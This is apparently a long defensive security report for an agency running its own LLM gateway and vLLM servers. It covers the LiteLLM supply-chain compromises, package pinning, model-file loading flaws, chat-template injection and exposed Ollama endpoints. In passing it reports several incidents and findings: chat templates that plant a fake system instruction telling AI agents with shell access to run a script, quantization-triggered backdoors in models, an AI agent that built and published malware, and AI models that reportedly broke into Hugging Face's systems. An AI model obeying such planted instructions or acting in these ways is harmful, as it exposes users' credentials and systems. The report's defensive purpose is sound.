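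Over the following days, the attacker added build jobs to internal repositories and used them to extract more secrets, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. On 13 October someone registered litellm.dev, a lookalike of the real domain litellm.ai, and the malware later sent stolen data there.

The attacker next tried to make the release repository build from a malicious copy of the source code. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off. A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

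The relaxed rule deserves only limited blame because, as Jensen and Wang point out, whoever held the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. Most of the damage came from the unrevoked key and the all-powerful token, and neither was part of the release process that LiteLLM had rebuilt.

LiteLLM's official pipeline built the malicious code, signed it and published it as version 1.107.0 on 21 October. It was on PyPI from 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. The Docker images stayed on Docker Hub until 14:20, partly because staff had to wake the people who had access. During that time the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to malware. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were unaffected.

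Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, though a victim would have had little reason to announce one.

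### Pinning and waiting

Pinning means fixing the exact version of every package, so that an installation next month gives the same result as today's. A good pin includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If even one byte changes, the hash no longer matches and the installer rejects the file. Tools such as `uv lock` or `pip-compile --generate-hashes` produce the list of pins, called a lock file. PyPI warns that the popular command `pip freeze` isn't enough, because it records names and versions without hashes.

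The lock file has to include the packages that other packages bring in. Making the lock file is also a good time to remove some packages. In May 2026 attackers put malicious code in version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, a package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because its developers had written their own connection to Mistral instead of installing the package.

An administrator can name a container image by its digest, the equivalent of a hash, instead of its tag. The digest always refers to the same image. If the agency had started its gateway from the `latest` tag, a routine restart during those two and a half hours in October could have installed the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade.

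Pinning can't protect an administrator who upgrades while a malicious package is available. Someone who created a new lock file at noon UTC on 21 October would have recorded the correct hash of a malicious package.

A cooldown covers this gap by blocking the installation of any release until it has been public for some days. PyPI gives three days as an example, and an administrator can set the cooldown once for a whole machine. The setting in uv is `exclude-newer`, and PyPI announced a similar one for pip with version 26.1. The exposures in 2026 were much shorter than three days: 2 hours 32 minutes for LiteLLM in March, 3 hours 42 minutes for the telephone package telnyx a few days later, and 1 hour 43 minutes for LiteLLM in October. The Xinference releases were gone within about a day.

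The waiting period is probably the most protection an administrator can get from two lines of configuration, but it works only if somebody else finds the malware before the period ends. The configuration doesn't cover container images, so administrators have to delay those themselves. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so administrators need a way to make exceptions.

Old packages can also contain vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, mentioned earlier, found that 75.8% of the 52 open-source language models it examined listed vulnerable packages in their configuration files. Half of the flaws had gone undisclosed for more than 56 months, significantly longer than in Python software generally.

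These repositories belong to models, not serving engines, and a vulnerable package in a configuration file doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the flaw. The result still matters to anyone who installs the requirements list from a model's page unchanged, since most of those lists include packages with known flaws. Because of the long delay, a lock file with no known flaws today may well have several next year, even if nobody changes it. The agency should therefore check its pinned packages against new advisories regularly, not only when it upgrades.

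### Why a valid signature did not help

Projects can also protect their releases with Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named build process and gives it a token that expires quickly, so the project needs no permanent one. This would have made the March attack harder, because the poisoned scanner stole a permanent token. It might not have prevented the attack, since malware running inside the publishing job could use a temporary token immediately. LiteLLM's developers would also have had to move their publishing off CircleCI first, because PyPI didn't list it as a supported platform.

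Trusted Publishing also lets a project attach provenance attestations to its packages, which are signed statements of which source and build system produced each package. When a project that normally provides attestations publishes a release without one, users have good reason to be suspicious. This would not have helped LiteLLM's users in March, because the project hadn't yet adopted Trusted Publishing, so a release without an attestation looked normal.

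In October LiteLLM had Trusted Publishing and signed images, and neither stopped the attack. A signature on an image proves only that the holder of the signing key signed that exact image. LiteLLM's official pipeline held the key, and it built an image from the attacker's code and signed it. Anyone who checked the signature that day would have found it valid, because the image did come from LiteLLM's pipeline.

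LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched in November to signing without a stored key, which removes the risk of key theft. It now instructs users to check that the signature comes from the release workflow on the main branch of the release repository, and Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces these instructions. This check would probably not have exposed the October release, because the attacker had taken over that repository.

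Comparing the package with the public source would have worked better. Singh compared every file in the source archive of 1.107.0 with the project's GitHub history and found one added line in the build settings that made the build tool include a folder found in no public commit. But there were also harmless differences. The release tag pointed to a commit whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0, and four other files had small edits that legitimate releases also contain. An automatic comparison would also flag legitimate releases, and administrators soon learn to ignore false alarms. Projects would have to make their releases match their tags exactly before users could rely on this check.

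An organisation can also build its own package from the public source instead of installing the published one. This would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since the malicious code was never in the public repository, but not the Xinference attack, where the malware was in the source. Building from source also takes the most time and work of the options. Compiling vLLM for GPUs can take hours, and the build needs its own set of outside packages and tools, which the organisation must also pin. This makes little sense for two administrators with other duties, but a ministry that already builds its own software could add it to an existing process.

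### Mirrors and component lists

A private mirror is an organisation's own copy of the packages and images it uses. Servers download only from the mirror, so those in production need no connection to PyPI. How much this helps depends on how the mirror gets new releases. A mirror that fetches whatever a server requests would have passed on all the malicious versions of 2026 without delay, and might have kept supplying its copies after PyPI removed them. A mirror that holds back new releases for three days gives every machine the same cooldown, including those whose owners forgot to set one, and it can also hold back new container images.

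A common configuration error, adding the mirror to pip as an additional source while leaving PyPI enabled, removes much of this protection. Pip then checks both sources and generally picks the higher version number. An attacker can exploit this by giving a package the same name as one of the agency's internal packages and a very high version number, then uploading it to PyPI. The mirror therefore has to be pip's only source.

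An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It does not block malicious code, but it lets the agency find out within minutes whether any of its machines or images contains LiteLLM 1.107.0, even if another tool brought it in. Without one, the two administrators would have to log in to each machine in turn while the attacker was already trying the stolen keys.

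Searching an SBOM only for CVE numbers can miss poisoned packages. The official notice on the March attack, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, had the identifier PYSEC-2026-2 and one alias, MAL-2026-2144, but no CVE number. The scanner that reads the SBOM should therefore also use a database such as OSV, which includes malicious packages.

The table shows which measures would have kept the malware off a server in each of the three attacks.

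| Defence | LiteLLM, March | Xinference, April | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes, images by digest | Yes, unless someone upgraded that day | Yes, unless someone upgraded that day | Yes, unless someone upgraded that day |
| Three-day cooldown in pip or uv | Yes | Yes | Yes for PyPI, no for images |
| Mirror that passes on releases at once | No | No | No |
| Mirror that holds releases for three days | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also covers images |
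| Trusted Publishing by the project | Possibly | Unclear | No, already in use |
| Checking signatures or attestations | No, LiteLLM had none yet | Unclear | No, the signature was valid |
| Building from the public source | Yes | No, the malware was in the source | Yes |
| SBOM | No, but it finds affected machines | No, but it finds affected machines | No, but it finds affected machines |

The measures that would have worked every time take little effort, and users control them entirely. The more sophisticated ones depend on the project, so an attacker who takes over the project controls them too. The agency should begin with a lock file, digests and a cooldown, and add a mirror when it has somewhere to run one. It can also check signatures, which takes little effort and detects copies that someone altered after the build.

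### Checking an installation

A reviewer can test most of this without reading any source code:

- Change one character of a hash in a copy of the lock file and install from it on a test machine. The installer should refuse.
- Ask for a release that came out yesterday. The installer or the mirror should refuse that as well.
- Search the startup scripts for container images. Each should have a digest, and none should rely on `latest` alone.
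- Try to download a package from PyPI on the production server. Only the mirror should be reachable.
- Compare the packages on the running server with the lock file and the SBOM. Extra packages usually mean that somebody installed something by hand.
- List all `.pth` files and any `sitecustomize.py` in site-packages, using the operating system's own tools and not Python. Some legitimate packages install such files, so the reviewer should compare them with a clean installation of the same versions.

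The reviewer should repeat these tests on the machines that build the agency's images and on the administrators' own computers. Many of the files stolen in March came from build runners, and an administrator's laptop often holds more passwords than the server does.

The agency should also have a record of what happened the last time someone accidentally exposed a key. The record should show the date the agency revoked the key and that someone then tried the old key to confirm it no longer worked. LiteLLM's staff quickly found their exposed key and removed it from view, but the attacker used it more than four months later.

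### After a bad install

If the agency finds that it installed a malicious release, the order of the first steps matters.

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but keep a copy of its disk and logs for the investigation.
2. Don't start Python or pip on it. In October, either would have run the malware again.
3. Stop other machines from installing the same release. This means blocking it on the mirror and clearing pip's cache and any stored container images.
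4. Rebuild the machine from a clean image with an earlier version. For October, LiteLLM recommended 1.106.2.
5. From a different, clean machine, replace every password, key and token that the affected machine could reach.
6. Search the logs of cloud accounts, code repositories and the gateway for use of the old credentials.

An administrator should disconnect an infected machine before replacing the passwords, even though the attacker could be using them already. The backdoor in the October malware ran the stealer again every hour, so it would have collected the new passwords from any machine that was still running and connected. Disconnecting takes only a minute. The administrator should then replace the passwords the same day, given how soon the attacker began testing stolen cloud credentials.

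Only deleting the package is risky, even when the malware seems simple. Satou found nothing in the Xinference malware that would have let it survive removal, but still recommended rebuilding from a trusted starting point. The March LiteLLM malware could survive removal, so an organisation that uses Kubernetes also has to look for containers it didn't start, which may be on machines where nobody installed LiteLLM.

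The agency has to replace every credential the attacker could have taken, because it may not be able to find out which ones were stolen. The October malware encrypted what it stole before sending it, and PyTorchKR notes that even a full recording of the network traffic wouldn't reveal the contents. For the agency's gateway, the credentials to replace would include the keys of all 300 users, the password of the gateway's database, the keys the gateway uses to reach the two model servers, and the administrators' SSH keys. The stealer looked for credentials and not for citizens' letters, but the backdoor could run any code its operator chose, so the agency would have to assume that someone might also have read the prompts and answers in the gateway's log.

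## Loading model files safely

The agency next downloads the model. Good answers from a model are no evidence that its file is safe to load, though administrators tend to judge models by their answers. An attacker can copy a popular model and change a few bytes in the file's header or one line in its settings without changing the weights. The copy gives the same answers as the original, but the attack happens while the engine loads the file, before anyone enters a prompt.

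A model's popularity is also poor evidence that it is safe. In May 2026, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* reports that it contained a program that stole data from the machines it ran on. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. That malware ran only if the user started a script by hand, but other attacks run when the user loads a model with the ordinary command.

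### How an engine reads a GGUF file

llama.cpp's GGUF format packs the settings, chat template and weights into one file. Sen, Longoria and Liu, in *LIMA*, a study of flaws in model loading, divide the reading of such a file into stages, roughly as follows:

1. The loader reads the header, which gives the number of metadata entries and the number of tensors. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as one of the weight tables in a layer.
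2. It reads the metadata. Each entry has a name, a type and a value, and every name, text or list comes with its own length.
3. It reads the list of tensors. For each one, the list gives the name, the number of dimensions, the size of each dimension, the type of number and the position of the data in the file.
4. It multiplies counts and sizes to work out how much memory it needs, and reserves that memory.
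5. It sets up its internal tables and copies the weights into memory, or maps them there directly from the disk.

Whoever makes a model file chooses every count, length and position in it. If the loader uses these values without checking them, a wrong length can make it read past the end of the data, a wrong position can make it copy memory unrelated to the model, and an unexpected zero can make it divide by zero and crash.

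The multiplication in step 4 can fail in a less obvious way. A computer stores a count in a fixed number of bits. With 64 bits the largest possible value is 2^64 − 1, and anything above that starts again from zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. Suppose a loader needs 32 bytes of memory for each metadata entry and calculates

buffer size = number of entries × 32.

The loader multiplies the number of entries by 32 bytes to decide how much memory to reserve, so a normal file with 40 entries gets 1,280 bytes. Suppose an attacker changes the count in the header to 2^59 + 1. The correct product is 2^64 + 32, which doesn't fit in 64 bits, so the result wraps around to 32. The loader reserves 32 bytes, enough for one entry, and then starts reading entries in a loop. It writes the second entry past the end of the buffer, over whatever the program keeps there.

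The file needs only a handful of entries, not 2^59, because the damage starts with the second one. The attacker chooses the content of those entries, and so controls what the loader writes over its own memory. Often the program crashes, but with careful preparation the attacker may be able to overwrite an address that the program uses to find its next instructions, and so take control of the program.

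The loader can prevent this overflow with one comparison, by rejecting any count above (2^64 − 1) / 32 before multiplying. It can also compare the count with the file size, since a 5 GB file can't hold 576 quadrillion entries. Sen and colleagues found that most of the real fixes were this small. One of them fixed CVE-2024-23605, which let an attacker use the count of metadata entries to write past a buffer in llama.cpp.

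Developers can easily forget such checks, even though they are simple to write, because a format like GGUF has many fields and llama.cpp keeps adding model types that use them. Tokarev and Itach (2026) reported ten more llama.cpp flaws in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, half of them still unpatched when they checked in June.

### Pickle and safetensors

Loading a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code without exploiting a bug. PyTorch, the Python library that developers use to train most open-weight models, traditionally saves weights with pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One kind of instruction calls a named function with arguments from the file, which is useful for turning raw numbers back into a tensor, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands instead. Python executes the instructions as it reads them, so these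 commands run before the program has a model to inspect.

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, `weights_only=True`, that allows only the functions needed to rebuild weights. It has been the default since version 2.6. In earlier versions, a crafted file could still run code in this mode (CVE-2025-32434, CVSS score 9.8), so anyone who had followed the official advice to use it was exposed until they upgraded.

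Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, eliminates the problem because it has no instruction that calls a function. A safetensors file consists of a short table with the name, type, shape and position of each tensor, followed by the tensors' values. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the safetensors loader also rejects a file if the tensors don't exactly fill the space after the table. GGUF loaders, by contrast, ignore any bytes after the last tensor, so an attacker can append a whole program to the file.

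Most current models are available as safetensors, so the agency loses little by refusing other formats. Setting vLLM's load format to safetensors stops the engine from falling back to pickle files when it finds no safetensors files. But the format protects only the weights. The model folder also contains settings, a chat template and sometimes Python code, and the program that reads these files can have bugs.

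### Custom model code

Some new models have a design that the usual libraries don't support yet, so their publishers include Python files that implement it. The model's settings file, `config.json`, names the Python classes to load. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, is supposed to run these files only if the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. vLLM has an option of the same name, which is also off by default.

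ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by the security company JFrog on a fake Llama model that an AI agent built and published on 24 November. The model's settings file pointed to Python files that collected environment variables and Kubernetes credentials. The agent also hid the same code in two pickle files and put an attack in the chat template. Default settings in current versions of transformers and PyTorch block all three methods.

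The malware sent what it stole to another Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that lets a server reach Hugging Face would also have let the data out. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. The only known victim was the agent, which had tested the malware on its own machine and published its own keys.

Defaults like these have failed several times in 2026. Pluto Security found a way to bypass `trust_remote_code=False` in transformers (CVE-2026-4372). The library copied every field in `config.json` onto its settings object, including an internal field that selects the code for one part of the model's computation. One added line in `config.json` could set that field to the name of a Hugging Face repository, and transformers would then download a Python package from there and run it without checking `trust_remote_code`.

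The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions in the six months before the fix. The 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period better indicate how many machines were exposed, though those machines were often GPU machines with valuable credentials.

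Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine changes, and the CVE came out 81 days later. An administrator who upgrades only in response to CVEs would have kept running the vulnerable version for those 81 days.

*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July three similar flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. One arose because the library checked the settings file in one request and fetched the model in another about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could add code that the check never covered. An attacker can't time this for a particular victim, but if a popular repository briefly contains the malicious version, some people downloading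 from it will probably get that version.

Downloading the model first and loading the local copy closes that gap, but another diffusers flaw affected local copies too, so users still needed to upgrade to version 0.38.0.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder flaw in transformers. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file to disk before asking the user for consent. The library didn't run the file if the user refused, but the file stayed in a shared cache, where a later load of a trusted model might pick it up. Hugging Face had not published a patch when the notice came out on 1 September.

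vLLM had its own bypass in CVE-2026-27893, mentioned earlier. The agency should still leave custom code off, because doing so stops the simple attacks. But it should load each new model for the first time on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

### Chat templates that run code

Publishers write chat templates in Jinja2, a language that web developers use to fill pages with data. A template can contain loops, conditions and expressions. When a Python program renders the template, a malicious expression can start from a harmless object such as a piece of text, look up its class, and from there reach functions that run system commands. This attack is called server-side template injection.

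Jinja2 has two template renderers. The ordinary one is meant for templates written by the program's own developers. The sandboxed one blocks access to the internal attributes that a malicious expression needs. A program that loads other people's models should always use the sandboxed renderer.

llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, used the ordinary renderer until version 0.2.72. A malicious GGUF file could therefore run code as soon as the package loaded it, a flaw with the number CVE-2024-34359. JFrog describes this as the only publicly known case and notes that the same file does nothing in other programs such as Ollama.

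SGLang later had the same flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in the function that ranks documents by how well they match a query. According to Cullen, the malicious template ran when a ranking request arrived, so a server could load the model and run normally until then. The attacker didn't have to send the request. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* traces the flaw to a single function that set up the ordinary renderer instead of the sandboxed one, and lists all versions before 0.5.11 as affected. Upgrading to 0.5.11 or later removes the flaw.

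A developer who adds a function to an engine can easily set up a new template renderer for it and forget to sandbox it, even if the rest of the engine's rendering is sandboxed. Reviewers should search the engine's code for every place that renders a template.

### Chat templates that change the conversation

Templates normally add text to the conversation before the model processes it, and the sandbox doesn't prevent this. A malicious template can therefore add instructions that the user never sees. For example, it could add an instruction to leave certain facts out of the agency's summaries.

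Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. In three of the models, when a user's message contained the words "What is", the chat template inserted a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

The other account, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows trojan attached after the last tensor. Their templates were clean at first, so a check on the first day would have found nothing wrong with them. On 26 November, four days after creating the repositories, Mir2k replaced the templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted that command into PowerShell, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

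These attacks would probably have failed on the agency's GPU servers, which run Linux and don't give the model access to a command line. They could still have worked on caseworkers' Windows laptops, because the command appears in the answer and a caseworker could run it.

Five models in over three million is a tiny share, though a scan finds only the patterns its author looked for. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but an identical copy of one file was still in Ollama's model library.

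Anyone who can read a little code can check a template. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that the obstacle is that people don't treat templates as code that affects security. In January 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantized models (copies that use less precise numbers to save memory), and only around 2,600 of them had distinct templates. The agency can therefore usually compare a template with the one from the model's original publisher. It can also start the engine with its own reviewed template, which overrides the one in the model file.

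### The LIMA study

The most systematic evidence on these problems comes from *LIMA*, which Sen and colleagues presented at the security conference WOOT in August 2026. They searched the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for flaws in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI, and collected 60. Of these, 16 were rated critical and 25 high. All three authors classified every flaw independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They reproduced 58 of the flaws in containers, after writing their own attack examples for 24 that had no public one.

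| Class of flaw | Flaws | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files | 25 | llama.cpp 12, Ollama 11, vLLM 2 |
| Poor checking of requests | 17 | vLLM 11, Ollama 3, LocalAI 3 |
| Unsafe deserialization between parts of the server | 7 | vLLM 7 |
| Exposed network services | 5 | llama.cpp 3, vLLM 1, Ollama 1 |
| Cache poisoning and timing leaks | 4 | vLLM 4 |
| Weak web interfaces | 2 | LocalAI 2 |

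Model files account for 42% of the total, but the share varies widely between projects. They account for 23 of 30 in llama.cpp and Ollama combined, but only 2 of 25 in vLLM. Model files are therefore the main concern for someone who runs llama.cpp on a workstation, while the agency, which runs vLLM, faces more risk from hostile requests. The seven deserialization flaws involve pickle messages between vLLM's own processes, which an attacker reaches over the network rather than through a model.

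Of the 25 model-file flaws, 11 let a malformed file corrupt or misread memory in llama.cpp, and seven let such a file crash Ollama. Four were in how Ollama downloads models from a registry. For example, a hostile registry could supply a crafted file name to make Ollama write outside its model folder. The remaining three let a model run code through pickle or a chat template.

Comparing llama.cpp with Ollama also helps to show the benefit of a memory-safe language. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which let a program write past the end of a buffer unnoticed. Ollama is mostly written in Go, which checks every such access while the program runs. The same kind of unchecked number corrupted memory in llama.cpp but only stopped the server in Ollama.

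Sen and colleagues found a new example of this in Ollama 0.17.0, which a 48-byte file could crash. A GGUF file gives the length of a text as a 64-bit number that can't be negative, but Ollama converted it to a type that allows negative values, so a very large length became negative. Ollama then checked whether the length was greater than the size of its buffer, and the negative length passed. Using that length caused a Go runtime error that stopped the program.

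This is a real improvement for the agency, because a crash only interrupts work, while a stolen password is a breach. But it doesn't prevent every leak. trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* describes CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama's handling of GGUF files that let outsiders read other users' prompts from memory, even though Ollama is written largely in Go, a memory-safe language.

The authors also built a test tool that feeds crafted files and requests to running servers and watches whether they crash. It ran 33 tests on the four projects in about four minutes and found seven new flaws:

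- Two in Ollama, both from oversized lengths or counts that turned negative.
- Two in llama.cpp, where a deeply nested grammar or schema in a request crashed the server.
- Three in LocalAI. A huge metadata count used up all the memory, a template in a model's configuration could reveal environment variables, and a configuration could name a system command that LocalAI then ran.

Five of the seven flaws come from model files or model configurations, though the study classifies only four as model-file flaws. The LocalAI command flaw is the most serious because LocalAI runs as root in its container by default. An attacker must be able to import a configuration into the server to exploit it.

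The LocalAI memory flaw involved the same count as CVE-2024-23605, which llama.cpp had already fixed. LocalAI used a different parser, written by other developers in another language, and that parser lacked the check. An administrator who reads about a GGUF flaw in one program should find out whether other programs check the affected field.

The study also reports that 13 known CVEs could still be exploited in the latest releases, but its tests support this for at most four. The other nine are in vLLM, and the study tested version 0.8.3, although the project had reached 0.18.0 by the end of March 2026. Those results therefore don't show whether current vLLM is vulnerable. The remaining four CVEs were in Ollama 0.17.0 and LocalAI 3.12.1. Even that figure is uncertain, because the study counts LocalAI's three as model-file flaws while its classification lists none for LocalAI.

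Other limits affect how far the results carry:

- The authors searched one database by project name, so they missed silent fixes and may have missed flaws recorded only under the name of a shared library.
- They covered four projects, and SGLang wasn't among them.
- Their crafted model files were all GGUF. They sent vLLM only requests, so the lack of new vLLM flaws is no evidence about how safely it loads models.
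- Their tool notices crashes, error messages and some leaks. It would miss a file that corrupts memory while the server keeps running, which is what a skilled attacker wants.

The 42% is a share of published flaws, not of attacks. None of the five malicious models that Düzgün found used a parser flaw.

### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, and several companies sell scanners. These tools are worth running because they are quick and catch careless attackers, but each has gaps.

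Picklescan, a tool that Hugging Face uses, checks pickle files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at Checkmarx found other functions that run code and weren't on the list. ReversingLabs' own researchers found malicious pickle files that were deliberately broken. Picklescan couldn't scan these files properly, but Python still runs the instructions before the broken part.

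Pickle scanners also miss attacks placed outside pickle files. Five hours after publishing the fake Llama model, the same AI agent published a second model that contained only code and settings, with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also raised no alert on the live Mir2k files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). In one of the two models, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a tool that read only the end of the file missed the trojan. In the other, the trojan was compressed and had no recognisable signature.

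A scanner that looks for dangerous functions also won't flag malformed counts and lengths, such as a large number in a header that crashes the loader.

No file scanner can tell whether a model's weights are malicious. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates a variant in which a model seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves after conversion to a quantized GGUF file. The paper tested three models and nine types of quantization, and in one scenario the rate of insecure code rose by 88.7 percentage points. Testing only the original model can therefore miss malicious behaviour in the quantized copy that an organisation deploys.

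Listing what a model folder may contain is safer than searching it for known attacks. The agency could list only safetensors files, the usual settings and tokenizer files, and a template identical to the publisher's. Anything else needs an explanation before the model goes further. Pluto Security recommends rejecting settings files with unexpected fields that begin with an underscore, a check that would have caught the transformers attack.

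### A procedure for new models

The agency probably introduces a new model only a few times a year, so it can afford to do this carefully.

1. Download from the organisation that made the model, or from a source on an approved list. Check the account name letter by letter. Copies by unknown accounts, including "uncensored" and quantized ones, need a much stronger reason.
2. Fix the revision. Every change on Hugging Face has its own identifier, and the download command accepts it. Without it, tomorrow's download may have a different template.
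3. Record the SHA-256 hash of every file. If the publisher signs its models or lists hashes on its own website, compare them.
4. Inspect the files on an isolated machine with no passwords, no route to internal systems and, after the download, no internet connection. Check the folder against the list of permitted contents, run the scanners and read the template.
5. Do any conversion or quantization there too, and record new hashes afterwards.
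6. Load the finished files there with the same engine version as in production and test the model's answers. A crash at this point is a reason to stop.
7. Copy the approved files to storage that the model servers can read but not change. Start the engine from that folder, with custom code disabled and with Hugging Face's libraries in offline mode.

Checking hashes became more important in July 2026, when, as Mascellino notes, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole internal credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. An organisation that had already recorded its models' hashes could check those models for tampering in minutes. As with packages, a hash can't reveal that the first download was already malicious, so a signature or a second source for the hash is useful.

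Isolation in step 4 protects the agency even if every check misses malware, because the malware has nothing to steal there and can't send anything out. Inspecting and converting files on the isolated machine doesn't require an expensive GPU, but testing a large model in step 6 does. For that test, the agency could take one of its two GPU servers out of service for an afternoon, remove its credentials and network access, and rebuild it before returning it to use.

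If a model works only with custom code, it is simplest to wait, since engines often add built-in support for popular models within weeks. If the agency can't wait, someone who knows Python has to read the code at the fixed revision and store that exact copy with the weights. The approval covers only that copy, so every update from the publisher needs a new review.

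## Controlling who can connect to the server and its internal channels

When the agency starts vLLM with an approved model, it opens several network ports. One receives requests from the gateway. The others carry messages between the server's processes, and most of those ports accept any connection without a password.

### The address and the key

A server program listens on one or more network addresses. The address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, exists only inside the machine, so other machines can't connect to it directly. The address 0.0.0.0 stands for all the machine's network interfaces. A program listening there accepts connections from the office network and, if the machine has a public address and no firewall, from the whole internet.

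Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, and requires no key. vLLM and LMDeploy check keys only if the operator supplies them, and HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* notes that LMDeploy's routes for distributed serving had no login of their own. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, the documentation for Intel's model server, tells operators to put the server behind a reverse proxy because the server has neither access restrictions nor encryption. The proxy accepts requests on the server's behalf and forwards the ones it allows.

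Container images and example files often override a project's default address, so the administrator should check the running machine as well as the documentation. On Linux, the command `ss -ltnp` lists every listening port with its address and program.

vLLM's key needs particular care. The engine checks it only on web addresses that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. vLLM documents many others on the same port:

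| Address | What it does | Key required |
|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions` | Answers a conversation | Yes |
| `/invocations` | Gives access to the same model functions | No |
| `/v1/score` | Scores texts against each other | Yes |
| `/score` | Does the same | No |
| `/pause`, `/abort_requests` | Stops or discards everyone's answers | No |
| `/update_weights` | Changes the model's weights, in some configurations | No |
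| `/collective_rpc` | Runs internal engine functions, in developer mode only | No |

vLLM rejects chat requests that lack the API key, but it answers requests to `/invocations` without one. An administrator who tests only the chat endpoint may therefore wrongly conclude that the server is locked. The project warns operators not to rely on the key alone and advises them to use a reverse proxy that forwards requests only to the endpoints users need. vLLM's optional gRPC interface has no authentication, so anyone who can reach it can shut down an engine that vLLM manages.

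### From a laptop tool to a shared service

Ollama's defaults make sense on a laptop, where the only person who can reach the program already owns the machine. There's little point in requiring a password to list, download or copy models.

When a colleague wants to use the same model, or the owner moves Ollama to a bigger machine, the usual instructions are to set `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0` and restart so that other machines can connect. Nothing else changes, so anyone who can reach the port has the same rights as the owner. They can run the models, list the installed ones, and copy the weights elsewhere using the pull and push functions. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), Ollama gives no warning when it starts listening on 0.0.0.0 and doesn't log requests by default, so an owner who later discovers the mistake may be unable to find out who used the server.

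Users have been asking Ollama for a built-in key since October 2023. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for a password check, but Ollama's founder declined it and recommended a proxy instead. He later explained that organisations authenticate users in many ways, and that Ollama should focus on its web interface and leave the rest to proxies such as nginx and Caddy.

He has a point about organisations like the agency, which needs a proxy or gateway anyway because a single shared key can't be used to distinguish between 300 people. The argument is weaker for someone who follows a short setup guide and has never configured nginx. LeakIX compares Ollama with Redis, a database that once accepted connections from anywhere without a password. Since 2016 it has refused outside connections unless the operator explicitly allows them. Ollama could do the same without building a user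 management system.

A missing login also makes other flaws easier to exploit. LeakIX estimates that about 1,000 of the exposed servers it found still had CVE-2024-37032, a 2024 flaw that lets a caller write files and take over the server. If these servers required a login, an attacker would first need a valid key.

### How many servers are exposed

The two best-known counts of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of 14. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys on *Silent Brothers*, which reports 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) publicised that figure in January. LeakIX, which runs its own scanner, reported 12,269 in February.

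Most of the difference between the SentinelLABS and LeakIX counts comes from how long each group counted. SentinelLABS included every host it saw at least once over 293 days, and about 36% of those hosts, or roughly 63,000, appeared in only one observation. LeakIX counted the servers it could reach without authentication around the time of its report.

A count taken over a long period probably also includes some machines more than once. SentinelLABS found 56% of the hosts it counted on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Many of these providers change their customers' addresses, so a scanner may record the same computer as a new host.

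The SentinelLABS data also contain a number closer to LeakIX's. About 13% of the 175,108 hosts, or about 22,800, appeared in more than 100 observations, and these produced nearly 76% of all sightings. This matches the "persistent core" of 23,000 hosts that SentinelLABS describes. The low tens of thousands is a more realistic estimate than 175,000 of how many open Ollama servers an attacker could find on a given day.

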